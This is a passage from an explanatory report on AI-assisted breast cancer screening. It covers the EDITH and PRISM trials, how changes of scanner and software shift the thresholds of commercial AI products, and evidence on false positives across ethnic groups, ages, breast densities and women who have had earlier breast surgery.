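- In the other, the software scores the examination first. One person reads it if the score is low and two if it is high, and they can see the result. A very high score always leads to arbitration.

Human arbitrators settle disagreements in all three. Each centre uses one product, chosen at random from those in the trial, so EDITH will not depend on a single manufacturer. Women take part unless they opt out. The researchers will count women whose images the software cannot process, such as those with breast implants, in the arm they were assigned to. This makes the result closer to what would happen in a national programme.

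The two primary outcomes are cancer detection and recall. The researchers regard one additional cancer per 1,000 women as a worthwhile gain, a figure they took from MASAI. For recall, an AI arm passes if it adds no more than two recalls per 1,000. This limit is far stricter than the five-point margin in the Google evaluation, although the Google margin applied to readings before arbitration.

The UK screens about 2.1 million women a year, so two more recalls per 1,000, the most the margin allows, would mean recalling about 4,200 more women a year. The margin includes all recalls, whether they lead to a cancer diagnosis or turn out to be false positives. If an AI arm recalled two more women per 1,000 and found one more cancer, only one of the two additional recalls would be a false positive.

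EDITH should also be able to detect a fall in recalls. If the programme recalls about 40 in every 1,000 women, comparing two arms of 220,000 women each should detect a relative fall of about 4%, or a somewhat larger one once the analysis allows for grouping by clinic day. However, the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) warns that AI may highlight more areas than experts do, and that more women may have to come back for tests as a result.

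The researchers will do the main analysis before they have counted interval cancers, which are a secondary outcome. They will do the final analysis after women have had another round of screening or more than three years of follow-up. Near the end of the trial, they will also run the competing products on stored images from the main study to compare their accuracy by make of scanner and by group of women.

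The first women were due to join in May 2026, according to the trial's registration. The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026) reports that recruitment began in November at Cambridge University Hospitals. Recruitment should continue until November 2028. By early December, the planned number of invitations had grown to nearly 700,000, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The NHS will change its reading process only if evidence shows that AI-assisted reading is as safe and effective as the current method, Zhang (2026) reports in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, citing the University of Cambridge's announcement. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

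### PRISM in the United States

PRISM (Pragmatic Randomized Trial of Artificial Intelligence for Screening Mammography) tests AI in the United States, where false positives are far more common and one radiologist reads each examination. It aims to include about 400,000 examinations, nearly all of them tomosynthesis, over two years at six medical centres in five states. Its leaders include Elmore, Lee and Miglioretti, whose work on American false positives is discussed earlier in this report. UCLA Radiology's *UCLA leads $16 million PRISM trial testing the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the disappointing record of computer-aided detection (CAD) as one reason for the $16 million trial.

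In the trial registered on ClinicalTrials.Veeva as *A Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance From Artificial Intelligence*, an automated system randomly switches Transpara on or off for each examination within minutes of the scan. Radiologists find out which only when they open the images. According to the registry entry, they cannot sort their list by the software's scores or add AI to an examination assigned to reading without it. This rules out the kind of selection that complicated PRAIM. Each radiologist also reads examinations with and without AI, so differences between radiologists should largely cancel out.

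Radiologists who use the software for half of their examinations may learn from it and read the other half differently, which would make AI's effect look smaller than it is. The researchers will track how each radiologist's results change over time and ask the radiologists how much they trust the software.

PRISM's primary outcomes are recall and cancer detection. Interval cancers are a secondary outcome that the researchers will trace through cancer registries, which will take longer. With 200,000 examinations in each arm and an American recall rate of about 8%, the trial should be able to detect a relative change in recalls of about 3%. At an 8% recall rate, a 10% cut in false positives would spare nearly eight women in every 1,000 an unnecessary recall, which is more than half the false-positive rate in MASAI's control group. The trial is still enrolling and has not reported results.

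## Why accuracy changes with scanners, software and sites

A trial measures how one version of a product performs on the scanners at the trial's sites. Other clinics use different scanners, and the trial's sites will eventually replace theirs. Either situation can cause a distribution shift, which is a difference between the images a system was built or calibrated on and those it now receives.

A shift can cause two kinds of failure. In a ranking failure, the software no longer reliably scores cancers higher than healthy examinations, and the AUC falls. In a threshold failure, the software ranks examinations as well as before, but its scores have risen or fallen overall, so the old threshold flags too many women or too few. A new threshold can fix a threshold failure but not a ranking failure. When commercial products have performed poorly on new equipment, the threshold has usually been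 the larger problem.

### How a small shift doubles false positives

In the earlier example, 80 of 10,000 women had cancer, and the classifier had a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 97%. Suppose the scores of healthy women and women with cancer form two bell curves of equal width, and a new scanner shifts every score by only 0.3 standard deviations.

| | Scores as calibrated | All scores higher | All scores lower |
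|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 60 | 67 | 52 |
| False positives | 298 | 565 | 145 |
| Women flagged | 3.6% | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| AUC | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

After the upward shift, the classifier finds seven more cancers and produces 267 more false positives. The AUC stays the same because the scores stay in the same order. Staff would probably notice this shift, since the share of women flagged nearly doubles. A downward shift is more dangerous because it looks like an improvement. Fewer healthy women come back for tests, and the eight additional missed cancers are found only months or years later.

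If a clinic uses two types of scanner and the software gives higher scores to images from one of them, healthy women imaged on that scanner can score higher than women with cancer imaged on the other. The AUC for the whole clinic then falls, even though the software ranks the women on each scanner correctly.

### What differs between two machines

A mammography machine's software turns the raw X-ray signal into the picture a radiologist reads, reducing noise, sharpening edges and adjusting contrast to suit the human eye. AI products work on these processed pictures, largely because hospitals rarely keep the raw data for long, according to *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026). Manufacturers process images differently. Of the four makes in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*,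 Hologic's images emphasise sharp features the most and Siemens's the least. Radiologists soon get used to a sharper picture, but the extra sharpness can change a neural network's score for the same breast.

Mackenzie and colleagues collected the settings of 498 British machines from test images made between January 2023 and February 2024. They found seven models and 36 combinations of model and software version. The 43 machines of one Siemens model had ten different image-processing settings, and one centre had a setting of its own. The X-ray dose on Siemens machines ranged from 80% to 150% of the standard level. The audit used images of a test object and did not run any AI, so it shows how many differences could affect an AI's accuracy but not how many do.

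None of the 498 machines was a Lorad Selenia, an older Hologic model, but that model produced two-thirds of the images in the large retrospective evaluation of Google's system. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* describes a British collection of about 40,000 examinations in which it produced more than half of the images. Most images in such collections come from old machines because a fair comparison with radiologists needs about three years of follow-up, so the images are at least that old.

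### Google's system in London

Between November 2023 and February 2024, Google's system scored new examinations at 12 screening sites run by two London services. The test was silent, meaning the software's output did not affect anyone's care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports the results for 9,266 examinations.

The researchers had set a threshold for each service using images from around 2016. They reviewed the results after about two weeks, found that the software was flagging far too many women, and reset both thresholds.

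| Women flagged | Google's system | First reader |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, initial threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 1, after the reset | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, initial threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 2, after the reset | 10% | 4.7% |

The AUC, calculated for each breast separately, was 0.98, the same as on the old images. The software could still tell cancers from healthy breasts, and only the threshold was wrong. The AUC was based on 73 cancers, all found at that screening, so a small loss of accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

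In live use, the additional flags would have gone to arbitration first, adding to the arbitrators' workload before affecting any healthy woman. But at service 1 the software flagged three times as many women as the first reader did, and an arbitrator who dismisses nearly every flag may start to dismiss cancers too.

The researchers could not wait for interval cancers before resetting the thresholds, so they relied mainly on the share of women flagged. They aimed for the software to flag no more than two percentage points above the first reader's share, and for arbitration to stay below 2.5 times its usual level. Service 1 met the two-point limit exactly, but Service 2 exceeded it by more than three points, which suggests that two weeks of data was too little. The share flagged varied widely from week to week for both the readers and the software.

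The most likely cause of the shift is a change of scanner. In the retrospective images, Google's system flagged 6.3% of women imaged on the Lorad Selenia and 10.9% of those imaged on the newer Selenia Dimensions. Only 4% of the retrospective images came from the newer model, but its rate is close to what both London services recorded at first. However, the women imaged on the two models may also have differed.

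The readers also flagged fewer healthy women than in 2016, especially at service 2, which widened the gap between them and the software. Cancer was more common among the women screened after the reset than among those screened before it, which would have kept the later rates up.

### A software upgrade in Aberdeen

In Aberdeen, only the machines' software changed. Before GEMINI, researchers there ran Mia on 55,916 past examinations from five Selenia Dimensions machines. Mia's manufacturer had calibrated it on several machine models, including the Lorad Selenia, but had never evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions. At the preset threshold, Mia flagged 47.7% of the women, although its AUC was 0.95.

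The manufacturer then calculated a threshold for the site, which revealed a second problem. Mia at first flagged 8% to 13% of women each month, and later 24% to 39%. The jump came on a different date for each of four machines, each time after the machine's software was upgraded from version 1.7 to 1.8. The staggered dates are strong evidence that the upgrade was the cause, because a change in the local population would have affected all the machines together, and Mia itself had not changed. The first reader's sensitivity and specificity hardly changed. Mackenzie and colleagues describe the upgrade's effect on the images as hardly visible to the human eye.

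Using separate thresholds for the two software versions (0.27 before the upgrade and 0.43 after) solved most of the problem. On examinations not used to set the thresholds, Mia flagged 13.0% of women and the first reader flagged 5.4%. Mia also flagged 91.4% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 86.1% for the first reader.

Setting the later threshold was difficult because so few women with cancer had been screened since the upgrade. The researchers had to give the manufacturer another 35 cancer cases from one of the machines. Any clinic would face the same shortage after an upgrade, since a service that screens 1,000 women a month finds only about eight cancers among them.

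### Thresholds set on the wrong images

Schurz and colleagues measured the harm from setting a threshold on unrepresentative images. They used the Swedish VAI.B mammograms and three commercial products, from Lunit, Vara and Therapixel. They set each product's threshold to match the radiologists' cancer detection rate, once on a representative set of images and once on a deliberately unrepresentative one, then compared the two thresholds on the same target images. The ranges in the table cover the three products.

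| Images used to set the threshold | Target images | Change in cancers detected | Change in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE scanners | Philips scanners | +11% to +33% | +63% to +442% |
| Philips scanners | GE scanners | −13% to −33% | −39% to −78% |
| Cancers from 2015–2019, healthy women from 2008–2012 | All | +17% to +19% | +87% to +130% |
| Cancers from 2008–2012, healthy women from 2015–2019 | All | −3% to +1% | −13% to +6% |
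| Women aged 40–49 only | All | +19% to +36% | +130% to +232% |
| Cancers in women up to 55, healthy women over 55 | All | +16% to +27% | +95% to +160% |
| Denser breasts only | All | +8% to +16% | +44% to +80% |
| All but extremely dense breasts | All | +6% to +7% | +27% to +35% |

The make of scanner mattered most. A 442% increase would raise a false-positive rate of 3% to 16%. In the opposite error, false positives fell by as much as 78%, which would look like an improvement on its own, but the software missed up to a third of the cancers it should have flagged.

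The results varied by year mainly because the equipment changed between the two periods. As for age, all three products ranked cancers less well in younger women, so matching the radiologists in that group probably required a low threshold, which flagged too many older women.

The density results are harder to explain. Setting the threshold without extremely dense breasts, which only about 3% of screened women have, still raised false positives by more than a quarter. Thresholds set only on the less dense breasts also raised them, by 4% to 36%. If dense breasts simply scored higher or lower, thresholds set on the two halves of the density scale should have shifted in opposite directions. The method may explain part of the effect, because the threshold had to match the radiologists' detection rate, which also differed between the groups.

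No product was robust to every kind of mismatch. When thresholds set on GE images were applied to Philips images, false positives rose by 63% for one product and by more than 430% for the other two. But the product with the 63% rise had the largest increase of the three, 232%, when thresholds were set on women in their forties.

One of the three Swedish regions used Philips machines and the other two used GE, so the scanner comparison can't separate the effect of the make from other differences between regions. Age and breast density are unlikely to explain the results, because the women were similar in both. However, the AUC also differed between the two GE regions, perhaps because they had different models and software versions. A clinic therefore can't assume that a threshold will transfer between machines of the same make.

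### Three machines in one Swiss programme

A screening programme may use several kinds of scanner at once. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran iCAD's ProFound AI, which scores examinations from 0 to 100, on 22,673 mammograms from the Swiss canton of St Gallen. The median score was 10 for examinations from the Siemens machine, 8 for the GE machine and 3 for the Philips machine. Among cancers found by screening, the medians were 75, 74 and 28. A radiologist who interpreted a score of 28 the same way on every machine would not be suspicious enough of many cancers on the Philips images.

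Blum and colleagues first applied one threshold to all three machines, then set one for each.

| | Siemens | GE | Philips | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancers | 62 | 20 | 33 | 115 |
| Missed with a single threshold of 23 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 16 |
| Women flagged with that threshold | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% | 18.6% |
| Separate threshold | 37 | 30 | 16 | – |
| Missed with separate thresholds | 4 | 2 | 8 | 14 |
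| Women flagged with separate thresholds | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% | 12.7% |

With separate thresholds, the software flagged almost a third fewer women and missed two fewer cancers. It still missed 8 of 33 cancers on the Philips machine, a performance Blum and colleagues judged poor. They suggest that a programme might have to stop using AI on such a machine, and they suspect the software was trained on too few Philips images. According to an iCAD executive, most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

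The evidence for a ranking failure on the Philips machine is weaker than that verdict implies. The separate Philips threshold was the strictest of the three in practice, with a specificity of 92%, compared with 88% for Siemens and 83% for GE. A stricter threshold misses more cancers even if the ranking is equally good. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 85% for Philips, 88% for Siemens and 87% for GE. With so few cancers, these differences could be due to chance. The researchers also chose and tested the thresholds on the same examinations, which makes all the results look better than they would on new ones.

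Their method of choosing thresholds would not suit a real programme either. They maximised the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), which weights the two equally. With more than 100 healthy women for every woman with cancer, this produces many false positives. The separate thresholds flagged 12.7% of women, whereas the programme's two radiologists together sent 6.3% to a consensus meeting.

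In the Swedish VAI.B data, all three products had a higher AUC on Philips images than on GE images, but in St Gallen, Switzerland, a fourth product had its lowest scores and missed the most cancers on Philips images. Accuracy therefore depends on the combination of product and scanner, and one product's good result on Philips images is little indication of how another product will perform on them.

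### A new version of the AI

The AI software also changes between versions. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations, all from one model of Siemens scanner. The MASAI trial used version 1.7. Version 2.1, available to clinics since December 2024, has a redesigned network and was trained on more varied data.

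| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, screen-detected and interval cancers | 0.908 | 0.928 |
| Examinations with the top score of 10 | 11,963 | 12,605 |
| Screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 (of 737) | 642 | 689 |
| Interval cancers with a score of 10 (of 200) | 90 | 89 |
| Radiologists' false positives with a score of 10 (of 3,071) | 774 | 963 |

The new version is better on average, but most of the gain came from cancers that radiologists had already found. The number of interval cancers with the top score barely changed, as 23 rose to that score and 24 fell from it. Eleven screen-detected cancers also lost their top score, including three for which both radiologists had recorded at least intermediate suspicion.

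As the last row of the table shows, version 2.1 gave its top score, 10, to 24% more of the women whom the radiologists had recalled unnecessarily. In MASAI, two radiologists instead of one read the images that scored 10, and they could see the score. With version 2.1, radiologists would more often see a top score that supported a false alarm, but a study of stored images can't show whether they would recall more women. MASAI found no change in false positives with version 1.7, so a programme that installs version 2.1 is relying on a prediction that this finding still holds.

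### When the ranking fails

Larger losses of AUC appear mostly in research models. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, the AUC of models that judge whether a lump is malignant fell by an average of 0.12 on images from two outside sources. In *Robustness of Deep Networks for Mammography*, publicly available models had an AUC of about 0.7 on the full CBIS-DDSM collection of scanned American film mammograms. Earlier work reported 0.85 on a selected part of it, so the choice of images alone can make a model look much more accurate than it is.

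The best-known early test of whether models transfer to new sites began with the DREAM challenge, the competition behind most of the systems in the Freeman review. It aimed to reduce the false-positive rate of American screening from roughly 10%, according to *Reproducible biomedical benchmarking in the cloud*. Competitors submitted programs without receiving the images, and the organisers ran these programs on hidden data, mostly from the health provider Kaiser Permanente Washington.

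*Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* reports that the 31 final entries in the challenge had a median AUC of 0.611, and that the best entry reached 0.855. When set to match the radiologists' sensitivity of 85.9%, the best entry had a specificity of 68.5%. It would therefore have flagged almost a third of healthy women, about three times the rate the challenge was meant to reduce.

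Researchers later tested a combination of the challenge's models at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), on women whose images had not been used to build it. *External Validation of an Ensemble Model for Automated Mammography Interpretation* concludes that promising models may not generalize to new populations, even after training on large data sets. UCLA's scanners, all made by Hologic, and its patients both differed from those in the challenge, so the test can't separate the effect of the equipment from that of the patients. The regional cancer registry would also have missed women diagnosed elsewhere, and the study would have counted them as healthy.

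### Shortcut learning

One explanation for ranking failures is shortcut learning, in which a model learns a feature that accompanies cancer in the training images but is unrelated to the disease. In the earlier example, the cancers came from a specialist hospital and the healthy examinations from a screening van. Suppose the hospital's scanner leaves a faint pattern of noise on every image. A model that detects this pattern will separate the two groups almost perfectly, and training will reinforce this just as it would reinforce detecting tumours. In a clinic with a single scanner, the pattern is on every image or on none, so the model can no longer use it to separate cancers from healthy examinations.

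In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in screening data from Newfoundland and Labrador. The data cover 5,997 examinations, of which radiologists had marked only 149 as suspicious. Because there were so few positive examples, the researchers added biopsied abnormalities, most of them cancers, from CBIS-DDSM and from CMMD, a collection of digital images from China. They prepared all the images in the same way, used the same Newfoundland test set throughout, and trained only the last layer of an existing mammography network.

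| Training images | AUC on Newfoundland examinations | Sensitivity at a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland only | 0.737 | 66% |
| With Chinese abnormalities added | 0.644 | 55% |
| With American abnormalities added | 0.640 | 55% |
| With both added | 0.620 | 53% |

Every addition made the model worse, while specificity stayed between 63% and 66%. The researchers then trained the same network to identify which collection an image came from. It was right for about 99% or more of the images in each collection, even though preparation had given all the images the same brightness range, orientation and cropping. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues conclude that the abnormality model had drifted towards recognising an image's source. Every training image from outside Newfoundland was abnormal, so the source was a very useful clue. The researchers cite a chest X-ray model that could also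 identify the hospital an image came from and transferred poorly to other hospitals.

The experiment is good evidence that adding these images did harm, but weaker evidence that a shortcut was the cause. Being able to recognise an image's source does not prove that the abnormality model used it, and another result suggests that it did so little, if at all. The researchers also tested the mixed models on normal Newfoundland examinations combined with abnormal ones from both Newfoundland and the outside collections. Every outside image was abnormal, so a model that relied on the source should have done very well, but the AUC was only about 0.65.

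A simpler explanation is that the borrowed images mostly show obvious tumours, so the model may have learned to rely on obvious signs, while the abnormalities in a screening programme are often subtle. The starting model was also weak, with an AUC far below those of commercial products, and the test set would have contained about 30 suspicious examinations. Developers who retrain a whole network, or who can borrow healthy examinations from the same outside sources, might get a different result.

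### Calibration, harmonisation and broader training

Local calibration has the best evidence of any available remedy. In Aberdeen it cut the share of women Mia flagged from almost half to 13%, and in St Gallen it removed nearly a third of the flags without missing more cancers overall. It doesn't require access to the model's internals. Schurz and colleagues recommend repeating it whenever a programme changes its screening equipment.

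A few thousand examinations are enough to measure how many women a threshold flags, but measuring how many cancers it catches takes far longer because the sample must include enough cancers. If the software catches 85% of cancers, a sample with 50 cancers gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, and a sample with 200 gives about 5. At eight cancers per 1,000 women, 200 cancers means 25,000 examinations, and in the worst case a programme would need that many for each scanner model and software version. Using stored images of cancers from previous years reduces the work, but only if they come from the same equipment.

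A clinic in a hurry will therefore do what the London researchers did and adjust the threshold until the software flags an acceptable share of women. This brings false positives under control within weeks, but it is safe only if the software still ranks women by cancer risk as well as it did before. A model that no longer detected cancers could also be set to flag 5% of women.

Harmonisation is meant to prevent the shift itself by processing images from different machines to make them more alike. *MammoClean* (Zafari, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents free software that corrects the brightness and orientation of images and puts the records of different collections into one format. In its tests, models trained on data with errors performed markedly worse than models trained on the cleaned versions. However, correcting errors does not remove the traces a scanner leaves in its images. In the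 Newfoundland study, a network could still tell the collections apart after all the images had gone through the same preparation.

Programmes could also reduce variation between scanners by using the same type at every site, as Blum and colleagues suggest. Radiologists would then not have to interpret scores differently on each machine. But these programmes would still have to recalibrate after every upgrade, and at all their sites at once.

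Broader training data probably protects the ranking better than the threshold. Google trained its system on images from several countries and makes of scanner, and Mia's developers used images from four manufacturers. Both products kept a high AUC on machines where their thresholds no longer worked as intended. The research models that lost the most AUC generally had narrower training data, though they differed from the commercial products in many other ways. The training images also need to include healthy women. The images borrowed in Newfoundland added two countries and several kinds of equipment, but all of them were abnormal.

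The London researchers expect new thresholds to be enough for moderate shifts, but think large changes in how machines produce images may require retraining the model. Retraining changes the model's scores, so each site would then have to set its threshold again.

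## Accuracy across ethnic groups, ages, breast densities and countries

A threshold set for one scanner applies to every woman screened on it, even if the software scores some groups of women higher than others. A programme's overall false-positive rate may therefore be acceptable even though the rate is low in one group and high in another. The clearest pattern so far is that AI produces more false positives in older women and in women who have had breast surgery or a biopsy. The evidence on ethnicity is mixed, and few studies include enough cancers to show whether the software misses more of them in one group than in another.

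### Three meanings of equal accuracy

A classifier can be equally accurate for two groups in three senses.

- **Equal sensitivity:** it flags the same share of the women with cancer in each group.
- **Equal false-positive rate:** it flags the same share of the women without cancer in each group.
- **Equal PPV:** the same share of flagged women have cancer in each group.

If cancer is more common in one group, no realistic classifier can satisfy all three. Suppose 80 of every 10,000 women in group A have cancer, as in the earlier example, but 40 of every 10,000 in group B. The last column assumes that scores follow the same bell curves in both groups.

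| Per 10,000 women | Group A | Group B, same threshold | Group B, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Cancers flagged | 60 | 30 | 25 |
| False positives | 298 | 299 | 124 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 75% | 62% |
| False-positive rate | 3.0% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| PPV | 17% | 9% | 17% |

At the same threshold, sensitivity and the false-positive rate are equal, but a flagged woman in group B is only about half as likely to have cancer. Raising the threshold for group B makes the PPVs equal, but the software then misses five more of that group's 40 cancers. The reason is visible in the formula for PPV, rewritten as odds, with *p* again for the share of women who have cancer:

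PPV / (1 − PPV) = (sensitivity / false-positive rate) × *p* / (1 − *p*).

If sensitivity and the false-positive rate are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the PPVs must differ, unless the classifier never raises a false alarm or never finds a cancer.

A lower PPV in a group with less cancer is therefore not evidence that the software treats the group unfairly. Unequal sensitivity or false-positive rates are better evidence, because they mean that women in the same state of health face different chances of a wrong result. Even when these rates are equal, screening is a worse trade-off for group B, with ten false positives for each cancer found instead of five. The programme has to decide whether to accept that.

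### The Duke study of false positives

The best-known evidence of unequal false positives comes from Duke University in North Carolina. In *Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm*, Nguyen, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran commercial software on tomosynthesis examinations of 4,855 women screened between 2016 and 2019. None was diagnosed with cancer or atypia (abnormal cells that can precede cancer) in the two years after screening. The researchers selected the women so that each of four groups would be large enough to be useful: 1,316 White, 1,261 Black, 1,351 Asian and 927 Hispanic. The software was ProFound AI 3.0, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study of Mammography AI Software Notes 50 Percent Higher Likelihood*. Researchers later studied the same product family in St Gallen.

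The software gave each examination a "case score", which is for detecting cancer already present, and a "risk score", which estimates the chance of a cancer diagnosis within a year. AJMC's *Patient Characteristics Affect AI Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (2024) reports that about 17% of the women had a case score above 49, which counted as suspicious. These were all false positives, because no woman in the sample had cancer.

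The table gives odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals, for the differences that Nguyen and colleagues highlighted. They adjusted each odds ratio for the other characteristics.

| Group | Compared with | Case score | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | White women | 1.5 (1.2–1.8) | 1.5 (1.0–2.0) |
| Asian women | White women | 0.7 (0.5–0.9) | – |
| Aged 41–50 | Aged 51–60 | 0.6 (0.5–0.7) | – |
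| Aged 61–70 | Aged 51–60 | – | 3.5 (2.4–5.1) |
| Aged 71–80 | Aged 51–60 | 1.9 (1.5–2.5) | – |
| Extremely dense breasts | Fatty breasts | – | 2.8 (1.3–5.8) |

Odds are the number of women flagged divided by the number not flagged, so an odds ratio of 1.5 does not mean that false positives were 50% more common. If the software flagged 16.5% of White women, an odds ratio of 1.5 implies that it flagged about 23% of Black women, which is 1.4 times the rate for White women. An odds ratio of 0.7 implies that it flagged about 12% of Asian women. These rates fit the overall figure of 17% if Hispanic women were flagged about as often as White women.

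The odds ratio of 2.8 for extremely dense breasts applies to the risk score, although news coverage often presented it as a finding about false positives in general. Women with dense breasts and older women have a higher risk of cancer, so a high risk score is not wrong just because a woman stays healthy. Testing the scores would mean comparing the predicted number of cancers with the actual number in each group, but this sample included no cancers.

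### What a sample without cancers cannot show

The Duke study measured only false-positive rates, so it cannot show whether the software's sensitivity, PPV or AUC differed between groups. The result in Black women therefore has two very different possible explanations.

One explanation is that the software scores all Black women somewhat higher, whether or not they have cancer. Under the bell-curve model, an upward shift of 0.23 standard deviations would raise the false-positive rate from 16.5% to 23% and a sensitivity of 85% to about 90%. Black women would then have more false alarms but fewer missed cancers, and a separate threshold could remove the difference. The other explanation is that the software misclassifies as cancer some harmless feature that is more common in the Black women at Duke. In that case they would have more false alarms without a reduction in missed cancers.

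RSNA's *Age, Race Impact AI Performance on Digital Mammograms* includes one example that fits the second explanation, the mammogram of a 59-year-old Black woman with harmless calcium in the walls of her blood vessels. The software marked the calcium and scored the examination 96 out of 100. A single case cannot establish how often this happened or whether it explains the difference between groups.

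The study also can't compare the AI with radiologists, because its sample contained only true negatives and so excluded radiologists' false alarms. Radiologists may be just as uneven, or more so. A screening programme would probably not use a threshold that flags 17% of healthy women. If Black women's scores are shifted upward across the whole range, a stricter threshold would make the relative difference larger. For example, a threshold that flagged 3% of White women would flag about 5% of Black women.

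Nguyen and colleagues warn that radiologists who get used to the software's performance in White women may recall too many Black women. They want manufacturers to publish results for specific groups, and note that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not require validation on diverse data.

### Dense breasts and the false alarms of radiologists

A 2025 comparison at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), seems to contradict the Duke result on breast density. Tara Shahrvini, Erika Wood and colleagues ran Transpara 1.7.1 on 3,183 tomosynthesis examinations from 2013 to 2017. According to AuntMinnie's *False-positive DBT findings differ between AI, radiologists*, the false-positive rates were nearly identical, at 9.7% for the software and 9.5% for the radiologists. But the false positives were mostly in different women. Of the 541 examinations with a false positive, the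 software and the radiologists both flagged only 71.

| | False positive from AI only | False positive from radiologist only |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 233 | 237 |
| Dense breasts | 24% | 57% |
| Average age | 60 | 52 |
| Earlier breast surgery | 37% | 11% |
| Earlier breast cancer | 13% | 4% |
| Earlier breast images | 95% | 78% |
| Most common finding | Benign calcifications (40%) | Masses (47%) |

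The Duke and UCLA results on density are compatible because the Duke figure compares risk scores between women with extremely dense breasts and women with fatty breasts, while the UCLA figures compare detection errors between software and radiologists. Software can give women with dense breasts a higher estimated risk of future cancer and still be less likely than a radiologist to wrongly flag their tissue as a tumour.

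The UCLA figures imply about 56 AI-only false positives in dense breasts and 135 radiologist-only ones. If 45% of the women had dense breasts, a typical share in American screening, the software alone raised a false alarm in about 4% of women with dense breasts and 10% of the others. Radiologists alone did so in about 9% and 6%, respectively. *What a DBT Screening Study Reveals About False Positives* (Hall, 2025) reports that the researchers think the software may be better at telling overlapping dense tissue from a suspicious finding.

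That may not hold for other software. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* tested a model that classifies selected regions of a mammogram. Its false positives were 1.9 times as likely in heterogeneously dense breasts and 2.5 times as likely in extremely dense ones. Unlike the Duke figure, this result concerns detection, so dense tissue can cause classifier errors too. The UCLA result comes from one centre, one make of scanner and one product, and the examinations were not consecutive.

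### Older women and women with earlier operations

The Duke and UCLA results on age agree, even though the studies used different products. At Duke, women in their seventies were the most likely to have a false-positive detection score, and women in their forties were the least likely. At UCLA, women with AI-only false positives were on average eight years older than those with radiologist-only false positives. Radiologists show the opposite pattern. Allegretto reports that older women had fewer false positives than younger women in the American consortium's data.

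One likely reason is that harmless changes build up in the breast over the years. The software at UCLA often flagged benign calcifications and surgical scars, and the scars made up 12% of its findings. A radiologist can look up the operation or check earlier images to see that a scar has not changed, but this version of the software could do neither. Nearly all the women with AI-only false positives had earlier images for comparison.

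A Johns Hopkins study has since confirmed the effect of earlier procedures in clinical use. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) analysed 24,427 screening examinations scored by Transpara 1.7.4. It compared women who had had breast surgery, women with only a biopsy clip (a tiny marker left at the site of a needle biopsy) and women with neither.

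| | Neither | Earlier surgery | Biopsy clip only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 19,287 | 2,647 | 2,493 |
| Women with cancer, per 1,000 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Sensitivity, "elevated" score | 49% | 43% | 40% |
| False-positive rate, "elevated" score | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.2% |
| PPV, "elevated" score | 13.6% | 5.5% | 4.9% |

Cancer was about equally common in all three groups, so the low PPVs come mainly from the doubled false-positive rate. The two smaller groups had only 41 cancers between them, too few to tell whether sensitivity also differed.

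Most women with a clip but no surgery presumably had a biopsy that found no cancer, and having had one false alarm made them more likely to have another. Women with earlier surgery were on average eight years older than women with neither a clip nor surgery, so age may explain part of their result. But the women with clips were only two years older and had just as many false positives. A programme that checks its software's accuracy only by age could therefore miss the group at greatest risk of a false alarm.

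### Later evidence on Black women

No later study has repeated the Duke design on another sample of similar size. The other relevant evidence comes from different kinds of study, and the results are mixed.

A conference version of the UCLA comparison partly supports the Duke results. Black women made up 14% of women with false positives from AI and 8% of those with false positives from radiologists, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Mammography Study Compares False Positives Between AI and Radiologists in DBT Screening*. Asian women made up 16% and 9%, whereas at Duke they had fewer false positives than White women. These percentages are shares of all false positives, not rates within each group, and are not adjusted for age or earlier surgery.

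In the study of selected mammogram regions, race and age no longer predicted false positives once the researchers adjusted for breast density and image features. The Duke result remained after adjustment for age and density, but the analysis did not include earlier surgery or the type of finding. If harmless calcifications explain the difference, adjusting for them would remove it from the statistics but would not prevent any recalls.

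The largest data set with many Black women comes from ASSURE, a study of DeepHealth's software at 109 American sites. *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) compared 370,692 tomosynthesis examinations from before the sites began using the software with 208,891 from afterwards. Black women accounted for 154,300 of these examinations. One radiologist read each examination with the software's help. If the radiologist cleared a woman whose score was above a set threshold, a breast specialist also reviewed the examination. This happened in 8% of examinations.

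The table shows rates before and with AI, calculated from the published changes and rounded.

| Group | Recalls per 1,000 | Cancers found per 1,000 | PPV | Additional false positives per additional cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 95 → 100 | 5.6 → 6.9 | 5.9% → 6.9% | 3 |
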